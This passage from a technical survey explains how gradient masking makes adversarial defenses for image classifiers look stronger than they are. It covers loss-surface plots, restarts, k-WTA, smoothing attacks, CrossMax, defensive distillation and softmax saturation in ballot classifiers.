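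The larger step was about 0.65ε. From t = 0, a single step of that length passes three peaks and lands at t = 0.65, where the loss is 0.79 and the network misclassifies the input. A large step follows the overall rise because it is longer than the ripples. But it can't settle on a narrow peak, so the best step size depends on the surface and the attacker has to search for it.

Restarts help even if the step stays small. A small-step run that begins beyond the trough at t = 0.42 ends at a peak where the network misclassifies the input. A random start between 0 and 1 succeeds about 58% of the time, and at least one of three such starts succeeds about 93% of the time.

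On a real network, the share of useful starting points can be tiny. Mosbach's team ran PGD on the clean-pairing network from 10,000 random starting points around single MNIST digits and drew a histogram of the final losses for each digit. They marked the loss −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30, because a ten-class network must be wrong above it. For some digits, PGD exceeded this value only from a good starting point.

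If one run succeeds with probability p, at least one of r independent runs succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ʳ

If each run succeeds with probability p = 0.001, one run almost always fails, 100 runs succeed about 10% of the time, and 10,000 runs succeed more than 99.9% of the time. A 95% chance of success takes about 3/p runs. But if only one start in 100,000 leads to an adversarial example, 10,000 runs will fail about 90% of the time.

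An attack can be reliable even when the loss has many local maxima. Mądry and colleagues found many with nearly equal losses, so it hardly mattered which one a run reached. On the clean-pairing network, the losses at the maxima differed enough that the one a run reached could determine whether the attack succeeded. A plot of a plane can show that there are several maxima, but a histogram of losses across restarts better shows whether it matters which one a run reaches.

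### Cheaper ways to search a bumpy surface

The strongest MNIST attack computed up to 2 million gradients per image (10,000 runs of 200 steps). Mosbach's team therefore used their code repository, *evaluating logit pairing methods*, to invite other researchers to find attacks on the same networks that needed less computation.

*Square Attack* (2019) used a random search. The attack changes a randomly placed square of pixels and keeps the change if it brings the network closer to a mistake. One run with at most 20,000 queries reduced the clean-pairing network's accuracy to 6.1% and the squeezed MNIST network's accuracy to 2.6%, which is lower than PGD achieved with 10,000 restarts.

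SPSA also works without the network's gradients, yet it left these networks 54.1% and 44.8% accurate. This is probably because SPSA climbs an estimate of the local slope, so it can get stuck on the same peaks as PGD. Square Attack makes large changes and compares the results directly, so it can jump across a dip. An evaluator who suspects a bumpy surface should choose a gradient-free attack that doesn't depend on the local slope. Square Attack isn't always stronger, though. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with logit squeezing, it left 7.2% accuracy, while PGD with 100 restarts left 1.7%.

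Other researchers have improved the gradient-based search itself:

- APGD, a version of PGD, starts with large steps and gradually shortens them. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) describes this as a shift from exploring the ball to refining a solution. The paper's own attack changes the update direction instead, and it did almost equally well with five runs of 100 steps or one run of 500.
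- The FAB attack has no step size to tune, which *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) gives as one reason for its resistance to gradient masking.
- *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) chooses starting points that push the network's outputs in random directions, instead of changing pixels at random. The first such start was sometimes worse than an ordinary one, but the method did better as the number of restarts grew.

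Restarts are still a routine check. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reran PGD from three random starts per image to compare two designs of attention layers in image classifiers. The restarts made the attacks succeed more often but did not change the result of the comparison.

### A smooth plot of a squeezed network

Shafahi and colleagues used stronger squeezing on CIFAR-10 and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 30 gray levels. One network was 52.30% accurate under 20 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255, compared with 45.84% for Mądry's adversarially trained network. To check for masked gradients, they plotted the loss along two random sign directions for the first eight validation images and found no sign of a convoluted surface.

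Stronger attacks lowered the accuracy, only to 49.86% with nine random restarts but to 40.94% with 1,000 PGD steps. Shafahi's team called these decreases slight and said that more steps didn't substantially affect accuracy, but the total drop was more than 11 percentage points. They acknowledged that it left the network less robust than the adversarially trained one.

Extra steps helped the attack more than restarts did, which suggests that the main obstacle was slow progress, as in Engstrom's experiment. Restarts should have helped a lot if the main problem had been isolated peaks, as on MNIST.

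The plots were also a weak test for this network. They extended 10 gray levels along each direction, so no pixel changed by more than 20. Training had exposed the network to random noise of that size or larger, which directly encourages a low loss at such points. A smooth surface in random directions is therefore close to what the training was designed to produce, and it gives little evidence of how the loss behaves in the directions an attack follows.

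### Bumpy plots without a broken defense

Mosbach's plots also produced a false alarm. For the MNIST network trained with adversarial pairing and a classification loss on unaltered images only, the surface had a local maximum at the original image. An attack starting there cannot increase the loss by taking small steps within the plotted plane. The plot alone makes this network look at least as suspicious as the two that failed.

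Yet the network with this unusual loss surface kept 88.9% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 88.0% for adversarial training. Its accuracy fell by 7.1 percentage points between the weakest and strongest PGD attacks in the table, compared with 7.2 points for the adversarially trained network. The unusual surface therefore didn't make the default attack more misleading than it was for the adversarially trained network.

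The height of the loss helps explain how this can happen. If the network classifies the original image correctly with high confidence, the loss there is low. If that point is also a local maximum, the loss nearby is even lower, so the plotted neighborhood contains no adversarial examples. A local maximum is a problem for an evaluation only if a much higher one exists elsewhere in the ε-ball, and a plot in two random directions may not include it.

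Mosbach and colleagues wrote that the higher accuracy from adversarial pairing might reflect real robustness or only a distorted loss surface that still defeated their attack. Their MNIST results are consistent with both. The difference between 88.9% and 88.0% is nine images out of 1,000, which could easily be chance. When they added pairing to full adversarial training, accuracy rose from 95.2% to 96.6% under default PGD but fell from 88.0% to 85.7% under the strongest attack, so an evaluation with the default settings would have ranked these two networks in the wrong order.

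The results were weaker on the other two datasets. The next table gives accuracy at ε = 16/255, twice the usual value for CIFAR-10. The strongest attack used 400 steps and 100 restarts. The attacks on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, were targeted.

| Training | CIFAR-10, default PGD | CIFAR-10, strongest PGD | Tiny ImageNet, default PGD | Tiny ImageNet, strongest PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
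| Clean pairing | 2.8% | 0.0% | 12.2% | 0.7% |
| Logit squeezing | 27.0% | 1.7% | 12.8% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial pairing | 23.6% | 10.7% | 17.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial training | 16.0% | 6.7% | 25.5% | 16.3% |
| Adversarial training and pairing | 19.0% | 6.4% | 25.4% | 16.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the plots matched the attack results better. The network trained with logit squeezing had local maxima in its loss around some of the eight plotted images, and restarting the attack 100 times reduced its accuracy from 7.0% to 1.7%. The loss surfaces of the network trained with adversarial logit pairing looked suitable for a gradient-based attack, and restarts reduced its accuracy only from 11.7% to 10.7%. It did better than adversarial training, but its robustness was still low.

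On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial pairing without adversarial training failed almost completely. The accuracy of a network that Kannan's team released for this dataset fell from 31.8% to 3.6%. Adding pairing to full adversarial training raised accuracy under the strongest attack by 0.2 percentage points but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 4.2 points.

Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, offer an explanation for the mixed results. Expanding the pairing penalty gives

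‖z(x) − z(x̃)‖² = ‖z(x)‖² − 2 z(x)·z(x̃) + ‖z(x̃)‖²

The first and last terms penalize large logits, as squeezing does, and only the middle term rewards similar logits. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, adding a squeezing penalty to adversarial training produced slightly more than half the improvement that pairing did. Adversarial pairing may therefore cause some of the same gradient masking as logit squeezing.

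Summers and Dinneen tested for this at ε = 0.03 with networks trained entirely on adversarial examples. Under 1,000 steps of PGD, the paired network was 48.3% accurate and the ordinary adversarially trained one 45.2%. Under SPSA, the figures were 46.1% and 45.4%, so the advantage shrank from 3.1 percentage points to 0.7. They concluded that pairing probably causes some masking that PGD can't detect but also brings a real gain. The evidence for the masking is stronger than for the gain, because the remaining advantage amounts to only seven of the 1,000 images in the SPSA test.

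## Rough surfaces: discontinuous activations and random preprocessing

Logit pairing and logit squeezing leave the loss surface continuous, so an attack can follow the slope between bumps and use restarts to escape a low peak. Other defenses make the loss jump between inputs that are much closer together than an attack's step size. These jumps can come from a discontinuous function inside the network or from random choices that change on every run. In both cases, an attack usually does better if it averages over many samples instead of relying on a single gradient.

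### Keeping only the largest activations

*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) proposed a defense that deliberately disrupts gradients to make adversarial examples hard to find, even if the network still has them.

Each layer of a neural network passes its outputs, or activations, through a simple function before the next layer uses them. The usual function, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. The k-winners-take-all function (k-WTA) keeps the k largest values in the layer and replaces all the others with zero:

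φₖ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is one of the k largest entries of y, and 0 otherwise

A sparsity ratio γ sets k as a share of the layer's width, so γ = 0.1 keeps the top tenth.

ReLU is continuous because an activation has already shrunk to zero by the time ReLU switches it off. Under k-WTA, an activation can still be large when another overtakes it. The next layer gives the two activations different weights, so its output jumps. Suppose a layer has three activations, k = 2, and the next layer adds the activations with weights 1, 2 and −2.

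| Activations | Output with ReLU | Output with k-WTA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.900, 0.500, 0.499 | 0.902 | 1.900 |
| 0.900, 0.500, 0.501 | 0.898 | −0.102 |

The third activation changes by only 0.002. The output changes by 0.004 with ReLU and by 2.002 with k-WTA. A jump in an early layer can also change which activations k-WTA keeps in every later layer.

While the winners stay the same, the network's logits are a linear function of the image, so the gradient is accurate until the winners change. Xiao's team proved that in a layer with random weights, a small move is very likely to change the winners if the layer is wide enough. The required width grows slightly faster than the inverse square of the distance moved. The weights of a trained network aren't random, so the proof is only a guide to how one behaves.

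The jumps are dense in the space of images but sparse in the space of weights, so ordinary training still works. When the team tracked the loss of a k-WTA network as its weights changed, the curve was largely smooth, so a plot over the weights would not have shown the masking.

### A rough plot presented as an explanation of robustness

Xiao and colleagues plotted the loss around a CIFAR-10 test image along the gradient and a random direction, with 50 positions on each axis. The k-WTA surfaces were jagged, while those of ReLU networks were much smoother. They argued that k-WTA resists gradient-based attacks because its loss surface is jagged. This is a reasonable explanation of why the attacks failed, but it also describes gradient masking.

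The measured gains looked substantial. With ordinary training and γ = 0.1, the network's lowest accuracy across several attacks at ε = 0.031 was 13.1%, compared with 0.0% for a ReLU network. With adversarial training, the figures were 50.7% and 43.6%.

The team gave two reasons to think that attackers couldn't easily get around the jumps. First, attackers usually handle shattered gradients by substituting a smooth approximation, but here they would need one at every layer, and the errors would accumulate. Second, attacks transferred from other networks did less damage than attacks that used the k-WTA network's own gradient, so a common warning sign of masking was absent.

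That second test was weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) points out that even good transferred attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can't refute a claim of 50% robust accuracy. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) also criticizes the original tests for using only a weak transferred attack and no attack that queried the network.

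### Estimating the slope over a neighborhood

Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defenses published at major conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of all of them. They included k-WTA because it was an extreme case of gradient masking.

They first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40. The loss fluctuated strongly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the logit margin along one random sign direction, with pixel changes of at most 0.1%. The curve had nearly level stretches separated by sudden jumps.

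This line plot covers roughly a thirtieth of the distance to the edge of the ε-ball, which is 8/255, or about 3.1%. A 50-point grid from −8/255 to 8/255 has a point every 0.13%, so the whole line plot would fit between two neighboring grid points. A wide plot could show that the surface was rough, but a close-up was needed to show that the roughness consisted of plateaus and jumps. Repeated jumps at this scale are strong evidence of masking.

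The final attack estimated the slope from 20,000 random displacements around the current image x. Each displacement δ came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8/255, and the attack used both x + δ and x − δ. After 100 steps, the attack had reduced the accuracy of the ordinarily trained k-WTA network from 13.1% to 0%. It reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained network from 50.0%, which the 2020 paper gives as the original claim, to 0.16%.

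K-WTA undid most of the benefit of adversarial training, since the ReLU version kept 43.6% accuracy in Xiao's tests. It probably also gave misleading gradients to the attack used in training.

The 2020 paper is unclear about how the attack estimated the slope. Its text proposes querying the network and comparing losses at different points, but its formula averages the network's own gradients at the displaced images. *Beware the Black-Box* treats the attack as gradient averaging and says the team never tested its idea of a query-based attack.

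The two methods can give different answers on a surface with jumps. If δ has standard deviation σ, the slope of the smoothed loss is

∇ₓ E[L(x + δ)] = E[δ · (L(x + δ) − L(x − δ))] / (2σ²)

The right-hand side compares losses, so it includes any jumps between the two points. The average gradient, E[∇L(x + δ)], equals this slope if the loss is continuous; otherwise, it leaves out the jumps.

For example, suppose the loss along a line falls by 0.05 over each tenth of ε and then jumps by 0.15. Over the full distance ε it rises by 1, but its gradient is −0.5 per ε everywhere between the jumps. An attack that averages gradients gets −0.5 however many samples it takes, so it moves in the wrong direction. An attack that compares the loss 0.3ε ahead with the loss 0.3ε behind finds a rise of 0.6 over a distance of 0.6ε, which gives the correct overall slope of 1 per ε.

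### Random networks and attacks that smooth the loss

A loss surface can also stay rough after an attack has averaged out a defense's randomness. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues, 2022) studied four defenses that add random noise inside the network each time it runs. Their designers had tested all four with expectation over transformation (EOT). For example, *Learn2Perturb* (2020) reports 53.34% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with the gradient averaged over 80 random draws at each step.

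EOT averages gradients at a single image. Eustratiadis and colleagues also averaged over images nearby:

g = (1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∇ₓLⱼ(x + ηᵢ, t)

Here η₁ to ηₘ are small random displacements, and L₁ to Lₙ are the losses under n random draws of the defense. They called the attack WT-PGD, after the Weierstrass transform, which blurs a function by averaging it with Gaussian weights.

The team plotted each defense's loss around a correctly classified CIFAR-10 image, using the signs of the gradient as one direction and the signs of a vector orthogonal to it as the other. The surfaces were rough for all four random networks and for two deterministic defenses, k-WTA and Anti-Adversaries (which adds a layer in front of the classifier). An undefended network had a smooth surface, as did nine of the highest-scoring CIFAR-10 defenses on RobustBench.

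The team concluded that random networks tend to have rough surfaces even after EOT, but the plots alone don't establish this. EOT appears in the plotting instructions for estimating the gradient, which sets the axes, but not for calculating the loss at each grid point, so some of the roughness may come from new random draws at each point.

The attacks give more direct evidence. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ten steps of PGD, with 16 samples for each kind of averaging.

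| Defense | No averaging | EOT only | Smoothing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric Noise Injection | 50.6% | 49.1% | 48.7% | 34.8% |
| Learn2Perturb | 58.9% | 54.4% | 55.0% | 47.2% |
| Simple and Effective Stochastic Neural Network | 46.6% | 39.5% | 39.7% | 21.3% |
| Weight-Covariance Alignment | 72.0% | 58.4% | 61.1% | 53.3% |

The combination was stronger than either method alone against every defense, but it used 16 × 16 = 256 gradients per step, compared with 16 for each method alone. It was still stronger when each method alone used 32 samples, but 32 is far fewer than 256, so part of the improvement may come simply from averaging more gradients.

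The loss surfaces of Learn2Perturb and Weight-Covariance Alignment both looked rough, but attacks on them needed different remedies. In the paper's main tests, slow progress was the main obstacle to attacking Learn2Perturb, since increasing PGD from 10 steps to 100 reduced its accuracy from 56.1% to 20.5%, and smoothing then removed only another 2.3 percentage points. Roughness was a large obstacle for Weight-Covariance Alignment, where the extra steps reduced accuracy only from 61.7% to 58.6% but smoothing reduced it further to 37.6%.

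Smoothing also worked on k-WTA, but much less well than in 2020. It lowered accuracy under a 100-step attack from 48.2% to 30.7%, whereas Tramèr's team had lowered accuracy to 0% and 0.16% on their two networks. The networks may have differed, and Eustratiadis's team used 16 displaced images per step instead of 20,000. Averaging gradients may also have missed the effect of the jumps. An evaluator who stopped at this attack could have credited k-WTA with about 30% robust accuracy.

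Attacks that don't use the network's gradient can have the same problem. ZOO, which estimates slopes from small differences in the network's output, left k-WTA with 70.2% accuracy, while ten steps of PGD left it with 58.0%. Adding smoothing to ZOO lowered k-WTA's accuracy to 64.5%. Comparing losses at different points helps only if the points are far enough apart to show the broad slope.

### How Ensemble everything everywhere works

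Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, combined random preprocessing with an unusual way of choosing the final answer. Their defense has three parts:

- **Several resolutions.** The defense makes copies of a 32 × 32 image at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels per side, then enlarges them to a common size. It shifts each copy by up to three pixels, adds noise, and slightly changes the contrast and color. The network receives all four copies at once, as a single input with 12 color channels instead of three.
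- **Several layers.** A small linear classifier makes a prediction from each of many intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had found that an attack on the last layer often left the earlier layers' predictions nearly unchanged.
- **CrossMax.** This rule combines the predictions in a way that limits the influence of any single one.

CrossMax starts with a table of logits with one row per predictor and one column per class. It subtracts each row's maximum from that row, then subtracts each column's new maximum from that column. Each class's final score is the median of its column, or the k-th highest value when the predictors are layers of one network.

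Suppose that three predictors classify a picture of a cat, and that an attack has fooled predictor C.

| Predictor | Cat | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Average | 3.3 | 2.3 | 4.3 |

The average logit is highest for "ship" because C is so confident. Subtracting the row maxima, 5, 4 and 12, and then the column maxima, 0, −1 and 0, gives this table:

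| Predictor | Cat | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −2 | −5 |
| B | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| C | −11 | −9 | 0 |
| Median | 0 | −2 | −3 |

"Cat" now wins, so CrossMax has limited the influence of one very confident mistake. But it has also made the gradient less informative. While A and B both prefer "cat", the score for "cat" is exactly 0, and small changes to the logits don't affect it. The score for "ship" depends only on B's logits, so its gradient gives no information about how to change A's prediction.

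As the attack progresses, a different predictor can become the median, and the gradient changes direction abruptly. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this and compare it to a game of cat and mouse. Unlike k-WTA, CrossMax is continuous, because maxima and medians don't jump when their inputs change slightly.

Their strongest version without adversarial training combined three networks. Under the version of AutoAttack for randomized defenses, it was about 72% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The CIFAR-10 result came from 128 images, so its standard error is about 4 percentage points.

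The pair tested different versions of CrossMax and concluded from the results that the rule was very likely not masking gradients. In one test, on ten ordinary networks at ε = 4/255, the full rule gave 22% robust accuracy, while versions that left out or reordered the subtractions gave 0% to 4%. That comparison can't rule out masking, because masked gradients would also raise measured accuracy.

They also found that attacks on the defense produced changes a person could interpret, such as a cloud turning into a snowy mountain. They took this as support for their hypothesis that such models tend to be robust.

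### Fixed and averaged randomness in three plots

*Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), by Jie Zhang and colleagues, tested the defense with plots and new attacks. The plots show the loss surface of the full defense, the defense with fixed randomness, and the defense with averaged randomness. According to the caption, the full defense's surface is rough because of randomness.

Randomness can hide a slope in the loss. Suppose the average loss rises by 0.02 between neighboring grid points, while the loss at each point varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.3. The random difference between neighbors has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √2 ≈ 0.42, about 21 times the rise. Averaging about 450 draws per point would reduce that standard deviation to the size of the rise.

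With the randomness fixed, any remaining roughness must come from the deterministic parts of the defense. But an attacker can't normally use that surface, because the defense makes a new random draw when it classifies the finished image.

The averaged surface may also differ greatly from the surface for any single random draw. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) studied a defense that cleans inputs with a randomized image generator. The EOT gradient had an average correlation of 0.17 with the gradient for the draw used at test time. Perturbations made for different draws had an average correlation of 0.08. The paper concludes that EOT resembles a transferred attack more than an accurate estimate of the true gradient.

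### What the attacks added to the plots

The original attack had left the tested CIFAR-10 model with 61.8% accuracy. Zhang's team reduced this in stages:

| Stage on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 61.8% |
| First stage of the new evaluation | 54.0% |
| Crafting attacks on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% |
| Adding EOT | 27.5% |
| Further improvements | 11.3% |
| Best attack | 10.9% |

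On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 47.9% to 13.6%. The attacks' changes to images had looked meaningful to people, but this was not a reliable sign of robustness.

According to the caption, randomness causes the rough surface, but the largest single drop in accuracy, 21.4 percentage points, came from removing CrossMax when crafting the attack. Adding EOT lowered accuracy by another 5.1 points. These findings are compatible because random draws can make the loss visibly jagged, and CrossMax can mislead the gradient without making the loss jump. The effect of CrossMax is harder to see in the plots because they show the height of the loss. Plotting the defense with and without CrossMax, using the same fixed draw, would test that effect more directly.

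The effect of each step depends on the steps before it, so the stages don't measure how much each part of the defense contributes. In attacks by Eustratiadis and colleagues on Parametric Noise Injection, EOT lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points when added to plain PGD, but by 13.9 points when added after smoothing. Against Weight-Covariance Alignment, EOT lowered accuracy more when added before smoothing (13.6 points) than after it (7.8 points). If Zhang's team had added EOT before removing CrossMax, randomness might have seemed more important.

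The first version of the evaluation reported much lower accuracies, about 4% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced these results to a bug. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds. Each round could change a pixel by 8/255 from the previous round's result instead of from the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255. When Fort reran the code, the largest change was about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four.

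Zhang and the senior author, Florian Tramèr, acknowledged the mistake, and the corrected results are the 10.9% and 13.6% above. An evaluator can catch this kind of bug by measuring the largest pixel difference between each finished adversarial example and its original image.

The defense still has some measured robustness after the correction, but not enough to support the original claims. Fort also reported a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defense, under attacks that stayed within 8/255. This is consistent with the 13.6%, which came from a weaker demonstration version.

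Fort argued that some successful attacks had really changed what the image looked like. When he showed two attacked images to a lecture audience with a short list of possible classes, most people chose the same wrong class as the model. Two images and a short list are not enough to show how often this happens.

### Compression before classification

Roughness can also come from sources other than random draws and k-WTA. *Keep It Real* tested defenses that compress and reconstruct an image before passing it to an ImageNet classifier. Some compression models fill in plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves, to make the image look more realistic. The paper argues that this realism makes a defense harder to attack, and that the benefit doesn't come from masked gradients.

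Its plots compare a classifier alone with the same classifier behind a compression model called CRDR, set to low or high realism. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0544 for the classifier alone, 0.3343 with low realism and 0.3156 with high realism. The paper infers that realism doesn't increase masking, because the two compressed versions had similarly spiky surfaces even though the high-realism version was more accurate under attack.

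However, the standard deviation of the loss measures its overall spread, not its roughness. A smooth slope that rises by 1.16 from one edge of the plot to the other has a standard deviation of about 0.33. One surface could therefore be much harder to climb than another with the same standard deviation.

More attack steps also narrowed the difference between the two settings. The table shows accuracy under PGD at ε = 8/255 on 5,000 images.

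| PGD steps | Low realism | High realism |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.56% | 24.36% |
| 50 | 3.12% | 10.86% |
| 100 | 2.42% | 8.86% |
| 400 | 1.52% | 6.46% |

The gap shrank from 15.8 to 4.9 percentage points, which means that much of the apparent benefit at ten steps came from slowing the attack. High realism still left about four times as many images correctly classified after 400 steps, which is some evidence of a real benefit.

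The paper does not plot the loss for its clearest case of masking. With a compression model called Hyperprior, PGD at ε = 8/255 left the classifier 78.72% accurate, compared with 78.73% on unaltered images. Replacing Hyperprior's gradient with random noise barely changed the attack's success, so the real gradient was nearly useless. When the team instead used the gradient of a second network trained to imitate Hyperprior, accuracy fell to 0.02%.

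The same substitution didn't help against high-realism CRDR at ε = 8/255. It left 26.64% accuracy after ten steps, compared with 23.92% for an attack through CRDR's own gradient. CRDR's gradient is therefore much more useful than Hyperprior's, even though CRDR's loss surface looks spiky. None of the paper's four adaptive attacks averages over a neighborhood, as the attacks on k-WTA did, so smoothing might lower CRDR's accuracy further.

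## Flat surfaces: classifiers with saturated outputs

An attack has no slope to follow on a perfectly flat loss surface, unlike on a rough one, where the slope keeps changing direction. Cross-entropy becomes flat around an image when the network is so confident that its probabilities round to exactly 1 and 0, even if adversarial examples lie nearby.

### The arithmetic for two classes

With two classes, the loss depends only on the gap between the true logit and the wrong one, m = zₜ − z_w. The loss and its gradient are

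L = log(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

∇ₓL = p_w (∇ₓz_w − ∇ₓzₜ), where p_w = e⁻ᵐ / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

In exact arithmetic, neither the loss nor p_w ever reaches zero. But most networks run in 32-bit floating point, which keeps about seven significant digits. *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (Blanchard, Higham and Higham, 2019) lists constants showing that adding a number smaller than about 5.96 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. The term e⁻ᵐ falls below that limit once the gap m exceeds about 16.6. Then 1 + e⁻ᵐ rounds to 1, and the loss becomes log 1 = 0.

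Floating-point numbers are much more finely spaced near 0 than near 1, so e⁻ᵐ itself survives long after it stops affecting the sum.

| Logit gap | Computed loss | Computed probability of the wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 16 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 17 | 0 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 50 | 0 | 1.9 × 10⁻²² |
| 90 | 0 | 8.2 × 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| 104 | 0 | 0 |

FGSM and PGD use only the sign of each gradient entry, so an entry of 10⁻²² moves a pixel as far as an entry of 1. When the logit gap is between about 17 and 104, a plot of the loss is completely flat, but an attack can often still make progress.

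The surviving gradient is incomplete, though. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) points out that standard software computes the true class's share of the gradient as pₜ − 1. This rounds to zero at the same gap as the loss, so only the wrong class's share remains. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the true logit by 3 and the wrong logit by 1. The attack should darken the pixel to close the gap, but the remaining term makes it brighten the pixel. The sign is still right for any pixel that moves the two logits in opposite directions.

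When the gap m exceeds about 104, e⁻ᵐ is too small for a 32-bit floating-point number and underflows to zero. Some programs replace the smallest numbers, known as subnormals, with zero to save time, which lowers the limit to about 87. Once e⁻ᵐ becomes zero, every entry of the gradient is zero too, and PGD doesn't move however many steps it takes.

### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a defense that enlarges a network's logits as a side effect. It has three steps:

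1. Train a network with its logits divided by a constant T, called the temperature, before the softmax.
2. Use that network's probabilities as labels to train a second network of the same design, again at temperature T.
3. Classify new images with the second network at T = 1.

Training divides the second network's logits by T, so they have to be about T times larger to reach the same confidence. With two classes and T = 100, a confidence of 99% requires a logit gap of about 460. When the network then runs at T = 1, that gap gives the wrong class a probability of about 10⁻²⁰⁰, far below the smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number.

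Papernot's team reported that distillation cut an attack's success rate on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%. They attributed the improvement to gradients shrinking by a factor of 10³⁰, which happens when the logit gap grows by about 69. As with k-WTA, this explanation also describes gradient masking. In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported that the defense also stopped FGSM, but FGSM depends on the same gradients.

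In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) rebuilt the defense for MNIST with T = 100. Distillation raised the average sum of the logits' absolute values from 5.8 to 482. The original attack, which turns selected pixels fully black or white until the network gives a chosen wrong answer, succeeded 0.45% of the time.

The attack had failed for different reasons depending on which gradients it used. The published version used the gradients of the logits, which don't vanish, but it gave equal weight to changes in all ten logits. If a class's logit rises from −40 to −20, that class still has no chance of being predicted, yet the attack counted the rise as an obstacle. Distillation magnified this flaw. Papernot's team told Carlini and Wagner that, against distilled networks, it had instead used the gradients of the softmax outputs, which do vanish.

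Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T and used the gradients of the softmax outputs. The division restored the gradients, and the softmax gave very unlikely classes almost no weight. With a simpler rule for choosing pixels, the attack succeeded 96.4% of the time on a distilled network, changing about 36 pixels per image, and 86% of the time on an ordinary network, changing about 45. They had tuned the attack for distilled networks, so the comparison doesn't show that distillation makes a network weaker, but it leaves little reason to think that distillation helps.

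Their next paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), introduced three attacks that succeeded on 100% of images against both distilled and ordinary networks. It also compared several loss functions and found that the choice could greatly affect an attack's success. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledges that attacks can evade the original defense and proposes a variant.

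### Zero gradients in ballot classifiers

Saturation can also occur in undefended networks. *Busting the Paper Ballot* trained six classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a scanned ballot. One grayscale dataset had 42,679 images of clearly blank or clearly filled bubbles. Another added 423,703 artificial borderline marks. The first dataset is so easy that all six classifiers exceeded 99.9% accuracy on it with ordinary training.

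The team ran 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.031 on 500 filled and 500 blank bubbles and checked whether the whole gradient was exactly zero. For a ResNet-20 trained on clear bubbles, the gradient was zero at the first step for all 1,000 images. For SimpleCNN, a small three-layer convolutional network, it was zero for all the filled bubbles but none of the blank ones. On the blank ones, the average probability of the wrong class was 1.4 × 10⁻²¹, which corresponds to a logit gap of about 48. At that gap the loss is zero, but part of the gradient is still nonzero.

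The researchers traced the zeros to the final softmax by working through two borderline marks by hand. The first had logits of 49.2 and −48.6 and a gradient of zero, while the second had logits of 18.5 and −18.1 and a nonzero gradient. The difference of 97.8 between the first mark's logits gives a wrong-class probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, which a 32-bit floating-point number can represent only as a subnormal. The zero gradient therefore suggests that the software was treating subnormals as zero.

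To repair the attack, the team adapted a loss from Croce and Hein, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(zₜ − max zᵢ over the wrong classes) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by the same constant leaves the ratio unchanged, so large logits can't flatten it. Ballots have only two classes, so the team kept just the numerator, which makes the loss the negative of the logit margin. The table shows accuracy under APGD, the version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

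| Classifier and training images | Loss attacked | ε = 8/255 | ε = 64/255 | ε = 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, clear bubbles | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-20, clear bubbles | Logit difference | 100% | 50.0% | 0% |
| SimpleCNN, clear bubbles | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 50.0% |
| SimpleCNN, clear bubbles | Logit difference | 100% | 58.4% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, borderline marks added | Cross-entropy | 30.4% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
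| ResNet-20, borderline marks added | Logit difference | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At ε = 255/255, an attacker can turn any image into any other, so any accuracy above zero in the last column means the attack failed. The ResNet-20 trained with borderline marks also became more accurate under cross-entropy attacks as ε grew, even though a larger ε-ball contains every adversarial example in a smaller one.

A zero gradient does not prove that a network is fragile. At ε = 8/255, the ResNet-20 trained on clear bubbles withstood the repaired attack on every image, so its apparent robustness at that distance may be real.

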